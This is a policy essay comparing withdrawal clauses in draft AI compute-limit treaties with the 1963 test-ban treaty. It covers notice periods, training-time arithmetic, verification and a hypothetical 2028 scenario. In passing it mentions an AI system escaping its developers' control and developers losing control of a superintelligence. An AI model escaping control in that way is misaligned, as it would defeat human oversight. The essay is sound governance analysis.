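Two draft treaties that would limit the training of AI systems copy, almost word for word, the withdrawal clause that Gromyko and Harriman agreed on in July 1963. No government has signed either draft, and the agreements on AI that governments have concluded commit them to much less.

### Exit terms in existing texts

The Council of Europe (2024), a human rights organization of European states, opened a framework convention on AI for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024. Under Article 35, a party may leave "at any time" by notifying the organization's Secretary General, and it needs no grounds. Withdrawal takes effect on the first day of the month after a three-month notice period ends, so a notice received on either 2 January or 31 January takes effect on 1 May. The convention attaches no consequences to leaving.

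The convention's negotiators could accept an easy exit because it imposes few duties in the areas most sensitive to governments. National defence falls outside the convention, and so does most research on systems not yet available for use. A party also need not apply it to activities that protect its national security interests. A government that wanted to train a more powerful military model would therefore have no reason to withdraw.

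*An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), a draft by Andrea Miotti and Akash Wasil, would limit the computing power that anyone may use to train an AI system. Its withdrawal article contains a supreme-interests clause, requires six months' notice and sets no penalty.

The strictest text is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The institute is an American non-profit that wants governments to halt the race to superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. The text proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would prohibit training runs of more than 10²⁴ FLOP (floating-point operations, the individual arithmetic steps of a computation) and research that makes AI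 more capable.

Article XV of their draft borrows the 1963 treaty's grounds for withdrawal but requires twelve months' notice. During that year, the departing state must help the others certify that it will be unable to build dangerous AI. It has to hand over or disable its chip-making equipment and every cluster larger than 16 H100s (chips that many AI data centres use). If it works on superintelligence after leaving, other states may still respond with sanctions, sabotage or, as a last resort, military force.

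A state that left this agreement would lose its rights as a member but remain under the prohibition, whereas a state that left the Limited Test Ban Treaty would have been free to test. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that these measures go beyond any they could readily find in earlier withdrawal clauses.

*International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) recommends a five-year limit on training compute, during which a new organization would work out when it is safe to relax the limit. A party could withdraw on four months' notice because of extraordinary events.

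Washington and Beijing agreed to something far more modest in 2026. Concern about catastrophic risks had put AI at the top of the agenda before Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington in September, according to the Atlantic Council's *Don’t count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026). The two governments agreed to hold a dialogue about AI's risks and benefits and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reports that the White House said the dialogue would meet by November. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both announcements. The quoted sentences contain neither limits on AI development nor exit terms, and a government that lost interest in the dialogue could stop attending.

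By 12 November the two governments were developing the channel and planning to exchange methods for testing advanced models, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents*. Later that month Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen that AI should not launch major military strikes on its own, but neither side explained how this would work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026). Washington and Moscow agreed on their own hotline in June 1963, a few weeks before the talks that produced the test ban, so a small step can come shortly before a real limit. But they had already been negotiating a test ban for almost five years.

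China has also promoted a new body, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization. Its foreign minister, Wang Yi, signed the founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, according to the Foreign Ministry's *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026). AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026) lists Russia and Brazil among the 29 founding signatories. Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan and Vietnam signed on 31 July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). A state that leaves a cooperation body loses its seat, but the 1963 problems arise only when withdrawal lets a state resume a dangerous activity, as leaving a limit on training would.

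| Text | Grounds | Notice period | Consequences of leaving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1963 | Extraordinary events that jeopardize supreme interests | Three months | Free to test |
| Council of Europe, 2024 | None needed | Three to four months | None stated |
| *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, 2023 draft | As in 1963 | Six months | None in the withdrawal article |
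| Scher and colleagues, 2025 draft | As in 1963 | Twelve months | Loses large chip clusters; stays exposed to sanctions and force |
| Finke, 2026 proposal | Extraordinary events | Four months | Not specified |

### Grounds: what would count as related

Suppose the United States, China and other countries capped the size of training runs and copied the 1963 treaty's grounds for withdrawal. A run above the cap by a country outside the agreement would be the closest counterpart to China's 1964 nuclear test, and it would plainly be related to the agreement's subject matter. So would a violation by a party, or the anonymous release of a model that must have been trained above the cap, even if no government could tell who trained it.

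The wording would also cover preparations. Finke imagines an outside state, previously well behind, that acquires enough chips for a training run at the limit and starts building a data centre for them. If the grounds for withdrawal covered only completed training runs, the parties would have to wait for the run to finish, just as Harriman's wording of 19 July 1963 would have made Washington wait for a Chinese explosion. Waiting would be worse with AI because the outside state could copy and use a finished model from the day the run ended, whereas a bomb is used up when it explodes.

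Slow changes are harder to fit under a withdrawal clause that requires an "event". Finke concedes that a cap on computing power would not pause AI, because better data and algorithms would keep improving the models that developers train below it. A party that fell behind in this way would have the same trouble naming an event as an American government worried about Soviet underground testing would have had under the English text of Article IV.

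Trade could also become a ground for withdrawal, which it could not in 1963. Export controls on AI chips help determine how much computing power a country has, so a Chinese government could argue that a new American control was closely related to an agreement about computing power. Such disputes are likely to continue whatever the two leaders sign. According to Udinmwen, the leaders reached their understanding in Shenzhen while Washington was strengthening a ban on Chinese companies.

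The United States and China do not yet share a name for the subject. Trump and Xi agreed to call AI "super intelligence", according to *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026). The White House announced a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", but the Chinese State Council announced an "AI Dialogue". In a treaty with two equally authentic texts, a withdrawal clause that uses the phrase "related to the subject matter" could cover all of AI in Chinese but only the most advanced systems in English, since many researchers use "superintelligence" in that narrower sense.

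Negotiators could avoid most of this by tying the grounds for withdrawal to the training limit. "Events related to the training limit" would cover an outsider's data centre and arguably a chip embargo, but not a wave of AI-made election videos or a rise in unemployment. This wording is narrower than "events related to AI", but it would still let a party respond to events the negotiators had not foreseen.

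### Who would decide

In Moscow, neither side suggested letting anyone but the withdrawing party judge whether the grounds for withdrawal existed. The two draft AI treaties also leave that judgment to the withdrawing party, even though one was intended to have barriers to withdrawal.

States would probably insist on deciding for themselves whether withdrawal is justified. Much of the evidence about a secret AI project would come from spies, intercepted messages and satellites, and Scher and colleagues count national intelligence work as a key source of information for their system. A government that had to prove its case to a tribunal would have to reveal how it got its evidence. There is also no obvious judge. Their draft puts an Executive Council in charge, with the United States and China as its first members, and has it decide important matters by consensus. If that council also ruled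 on withdrawals, each of the two could keep the other in the agreement indefinitely, and neither is likely to accept that.

The drawback is that a party could leave for poor reasons. Finke rates the extraordinary-events condition low on accuracy, because a state's decision to invoke it shows little about whether AI has become safe enough to develop. A duty to state the events, as in the Non-Proliferation Treaty, would help a little, as would a duty to meet the other parties first, which the West proposed in 1962 and gave up in Moscow. The new US-Chinese incident channel would be a natural place to start such talks. The departing state would still make the decision, though other governments could refuse to accept its explanation. Finke notes that many parties to the Non-Proliferation Treaty still do not recognize North Korea's withdrawal from it.

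### Notice: three months and a seven-month lead

Three months was a short notice period for withdrawing from a treaty in 1963, and it is still fairly short. Finke reports that a four-month period falls at the 28th percentile of 86 international agreements that other researchers analysed, so most of them require longer notice.

Three months' notice may still be a long time for AI. Finke puts the American lead over China at around seven months in 2026, and Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that the nearest Chinese company would catch up about six months into an American pause. A three-month notice period is about 43 percent of a seven-month lead, a six-month period is 86 percent, and a twelve-month period is longer than the whole lead. In 1963 Kistiakowsky could compare three months with the years it took to develop a weapon system. A lead over a rival and a development time are different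 measures, but the contrast helps explain why three months looked tolerable to most senators then and might look dangerous to a government today.

All the parties would stay under the same cap until the notice period ended, so the United States would lose ground during the wait only to a country outside the agreement or a party that cheated. If China were a party, the most capable outsider would be much further behind than China. Scher and colleagues think the next actor after the two leaders would need a couple of years to catch up. A three-month wait would matter much less against an opponent two years behind, although the gap would close faster than usual while the leaders stood still.

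Training times matter as well. An H100 chip running at half its peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic performs roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second. At that rate, the time a training run takes depends on how many chips it uses. The table shows the times for a run at the Scher draft's limit and for a run a thousand times larger. Scher and colleagues estimate that training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, took about four times as many operations as their limit allows.

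| H100s, or equivalent chips | Time for 10²⁴ FLOP | Time for 10²⁷ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | About 2 years | About 2,000 years |
| 1,000 | 12 days | 32 years |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | 3 years |
| 100,000 | 3 hours | 116 days |
| 500,000 | 33 minutes | 23 days |

These figures are optimistic for large clusters, since chips lose time communicating with each other. They also exclude the months of preparation and testing around a run. But they show that a state with a big data centre could finish a very large run well within three months.

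In 1963 the notice period hardly mattered, because the United States would have needed at least that long to prepare a test. With AI, the notice period could easily be longer than the preparations. A company whose chips already serve customers could move many of them to training in days, so almost any notice period would delay it. Edward Teller's complaint that the treaty was too slow for the United States was weak in 1963, but a similar complaint about an AI treaty would be much stronger.

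Finke chose a four-month notice period based on how fast an outsider could catch up. The fastest frontier data centre so far took about four months to build, and the fastest planned one with a gigawatt of power will take twelve. A party that gave notice on the day construction began would be free of the agreement by the time even the fastest builder had finished. This reasoning is sensible, but it assumes that intelligence agencies would notice the site and understand its purpose on the first day. Finke points out that the period would need to be shorter if construction became faster.

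### Staying ready to resume

The West wanted preparation for nuclear tests to remain lawful under a test ban, and the Joint Chiefs made that preparation one of their safeguards. Staying ready for atmospheric tests was expensive and hard to sustain.

An AI agreement would have the reverse problem, because readiness to resume training would be hard to prevent. The agreement proposed by Scher and colleagues would let people keep using today's AI systems. The chips that run those systems can also train new ones, and the engineers who maintain them know how to do it. Ordinary commercial use would therefore keep both available without a separately funded standby program.

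Research makes withdrawal more dangerous. If an agreement capped the size of training runs but allowed work on algorithms, each side could save up improvements for years and apply them all in its first large run after leaving. The resulting model might be much more capable than any people had studied, and its developers would be in a hurry. Finke sees a similar risk in agreements with a fixed expiry date, since developers who expect no renewal would use the remaining time to prepare.

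McNamara's argument that readiness would deter a surprise partly applies to AI. If both the United States and China could resume training within days, neither would gain much by leaving suddenly. But the argument depends on the danger coming from a rival's advantage. A new American bomb test could restore a balance that a Soviet test had upset. If the danger is that developers lose control of a superintelligent system, as Scher and colleagues believe, a second hurried project would increase that danger.

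A prudent agreement would therefore permit some preparations and prohibit others. It could allow parties to run existing models and do safety research, while requiring them to keep large clusters under inspection and build no secret ones. A ban on algorithm research would be much harder to check. Scher and colleagues suggest interviewing researchers, monitoring where they work and placing auditors in high-risk organizations. They estimate that the leading companies employ about 5,000 technical researchers, of whom perhaps a few hundred are essential, so it may be possible to keep track of the essential ones. Governments would have to accept far more intrusion than the three inspections a year that were the most Khrushchev would allow.

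### Where the comparison with 1963 breaks down

The negotiators of 1963 banned only the tests that each side could detect from outside the other's territory. Some AI development can also be detected from outside, because large data centres use a lot of electricity and manufacturers can track their chips. But a satellite cannot show whether a data centre is answering customers' questions or training a new model. Scher and colleagues expect a determined intelligence service to notice large projects, but acknowledge that a few researchers with ordinary hardware might escape attention.

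This makes the withdrawal clause harder to use. A government can hardly give notice over a training run it does not know about, and if it withdraws on suspicion alone, it may leave an agreement that everyone else is keeping. Inspections would help. The draft by Scher and colleagues allows up to 20 challenge inspections a year in each country, the same number the United States first proposed in its inspection dispute with Moscow. But each inspection would need the consensus of the Executive Council, so the United States and China could apparently each block visits to their own sites as long as both were members.

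AI also has no close equivalent of the underground testing that made it easy for both superpowers to stay in the treaty. A full halt on AI would leave countries no permitted way to keep advancing, and they would have more reason to withdraw as the benefits they were giving up became clearer. A cap on computing power alone would let developers keep improving their algorithms, so it would probably last longer but achieve less, much as the 1963 treaty reduced radioactive fallout without stopping the arms race.

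The most uncertain of these differences is how much a short lead matters. In 1963 the United States could tolerate being a few months behind in warhead design because its forces could survive a first strike. Scher and colleagues warn that AI systems might one day do AI research themselves and produce substantially superhuman AI within months or a few years. Then a three-month lead could be decisive, and a government that suspected a violation could not safely wait. If progress stays gradual, a three-month lead will matter less, closer to how Kistiakowsky saw it. Governments would have to agree on exit terms before they knew how fast progress would be.

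The organizations that would resume the work are also different. Governments ran the nuclear laboratories, and Congress could have refused to fund new atmospheric tests. Private companies own much of the equipment for training AI and expect to profit from it. They would lobby for withdrawal, and once their government had left the agreement, they could resume the work without a vote on funding.

Yang (2026), in *US, China should treat AI risk like a pathogen, not a missile*, would replace the arms control comparison with one from public health. That comparison suits accidents well, because an outbreak usually threatens the country where it begins and so gives that country some reason to ask for help. The same could be true of an AI system that escaped its developers' control. The comparison is less useful for exit terms, because a state rarely expects to gain a military advantage by leaving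 a health agreement but might expect to gain one by leaving an AI agreement.

### The case for an easy exit and for a hard one

An AI treaty would need the Senate's consent, as the test ban did. Opponents could easily find the votes to block a text that required the United States to give up its largest data centres before leaving. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their agreement would cede the American lead in AI and impose costs on industry and financial markets. China and smaller countries would have their own doubts. Finke argues that governments will want a plausible way out because they will change their minds about AI faster than about most subjects. Finke also argues that a party with too little freedom inside an agreement becomes more likely to violate it.

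The need for ratification was a good argument for having a withdrawal clause in 1963, but it did not settle the wording. Washington dropped most of its demands over one weekend, and the Senate still approved the treaty easily. Senators today might likewise accept a six-month notice period as readily as a three-month one. An easy exit may also attract governments that do not intend to stay.

The opposing case is that a halt on AI works only if each party expects the others to stay. If any party could leave on 90 days' notice, companies would keep their training teams together and every government would plan for the others' departure. Scher and colleagues fear that if one country left to race for superintelligence, others would follow. The test ban survived with a three-month withdrawal clause, but it was under much less strain because neither superpower badly needed the kinds of tests it had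 given up.

Strict withdrawal terms probably would not keep a great power in an agreement. North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty and kept building weapons despite sanctions, as Scher and colleagues acknowledge. A threat of air strikes against American or Chinese data centres would be less credible than one against a weak state. A government that had to give a year's notice and lose its chips might also cheat rather than withdraw, which would give the other parties no warning.

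Physical controls could restrain a country more than promises can. Scher and colleagues mention switches inside data centres that would let the United States and China permanently shut off each other's clusters, chips that stop working unless several countries renew their licences, and keeping key equipment in third countries. Any of these would make it much harder for a country to leave the agreement and start racing. But they would also let a rival disable systems its economy depends on, and it is hard to imagine either government agreeing to that in a first treaty.

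Finke would prefer no withdrawal clause if no outside state had a realistic chance of developing frontier AI, citing the relative success of the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which limited warships. The treaty is a weaker precedent than it sounds, because it did allow exit. It bound its parties for about fourteen years, but after that a party could end it by giving two years' notice, without stating a reason, and Japan did. A similar structure may be useful for AI, with a first period in which no party can leave and a later one in which leaving is fairly easy. But warships took years to build, and few governments would bind themselves for fourteen years on AI.

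For early agreements, the easier exit is the more realistic choice, as long as the agreement also controls what a party may do during the notice period. A twelve-month notice period would not protect anyone if it kept the United States or China from joining. Governments could lengthen the notice later, once inspections had given them some confidence in one another.

### An illustrative clause and a test of it

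The following text illustrates how the 1963 bargain might look in an agreement to cap training runs. No government has proposed it.

> A Party may withdraw if it decides that extraordinary events connected with the training limit, including preparations by any state to exceed it, have endangered its supreme interests. It shall give all other Parties four months' notice, name the events, and within fourteen days meet any Party that requests a meeting. Until the four months have passed, it shall observe the limit and keep its large chip clusters open to inspection.

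The first sentence lets the departing state decide whether to withdraw, but its reasons must relate to the limit set by the agreement. The meeting partly restores the conference provided for in the 1962 draft treaty, but no one can use it to delay the departure. The inspections prevent the departing state from using the notice period to get a head start. They end when the state leaves, because the great powers would be unlikely to surrender their chips.

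Suppose the agreement is in force in 2028, with the United States and China among its parties and a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP. On 1 March a country outside the agreement begins building a data centre for 100,000 H100-equivalents, as fast as anyone has built one. By 1 April American intelligence agencies understand the site's purpose, and the United States gives notice of withdrawal that day. The outsider finishes construction on 1 July and starts a run of 10²⁷ FLOP, which by the arithmetic above ends on 25 October. The United States has 500,000 H100-equivalents and starts a run of the same size on the day its withdrawal takes effect. The table shows how the length of the notice period would affect the result.

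| Notice period | United States free to train | American run ends | Compared with the outsider's run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three months | 1 July 2028 | 24 July 2028 | 3 months earlier |
| Four months | 1 August 2028 | 24 August 2028 | 2 months earlier |
| Six months | 1 October 2028 | 24 October 2028 | 1 day earlier |
| Twelve months | 1 April 2029 | 24 April 2029 | 6 months later |

In this case, a notice period of four months would be short enough, but twelve months would be too long. This result depends heavily on the assumed number of chips, and the United States would have much more time if the outsider had a smaller data centre.

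The clause is less effective at saving the agreement. China would learn of the American notice on 1 April and could give its own the next day, which would take effect on 2 August. By mid-August both leading powers might be training far above the cap in response to a country well behind them. They would have four months to prevent this. At the April meeting they could agree to cut off the outsider's chip supply or offer it an incentive to join, and Washington could withdraw its notice if either worked.

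If the outsider had hidden the site until its run began, the clause would fail differently, because an American notice given on 1 July would not take effect until 1 November, a week after the outsider had finished. If a party had done the same thing, the others could have claimed that a material breach entitled them to suspend the agreement at once, but a country that never joined cannot breach it. Negotiators could close this gap by cutting the notice period to two weeks once any state exceeds the limit. The United States would then be free of the agreement on 15 July. But a mistaken intelligence report could also end the agreement two weeks after the president received it.
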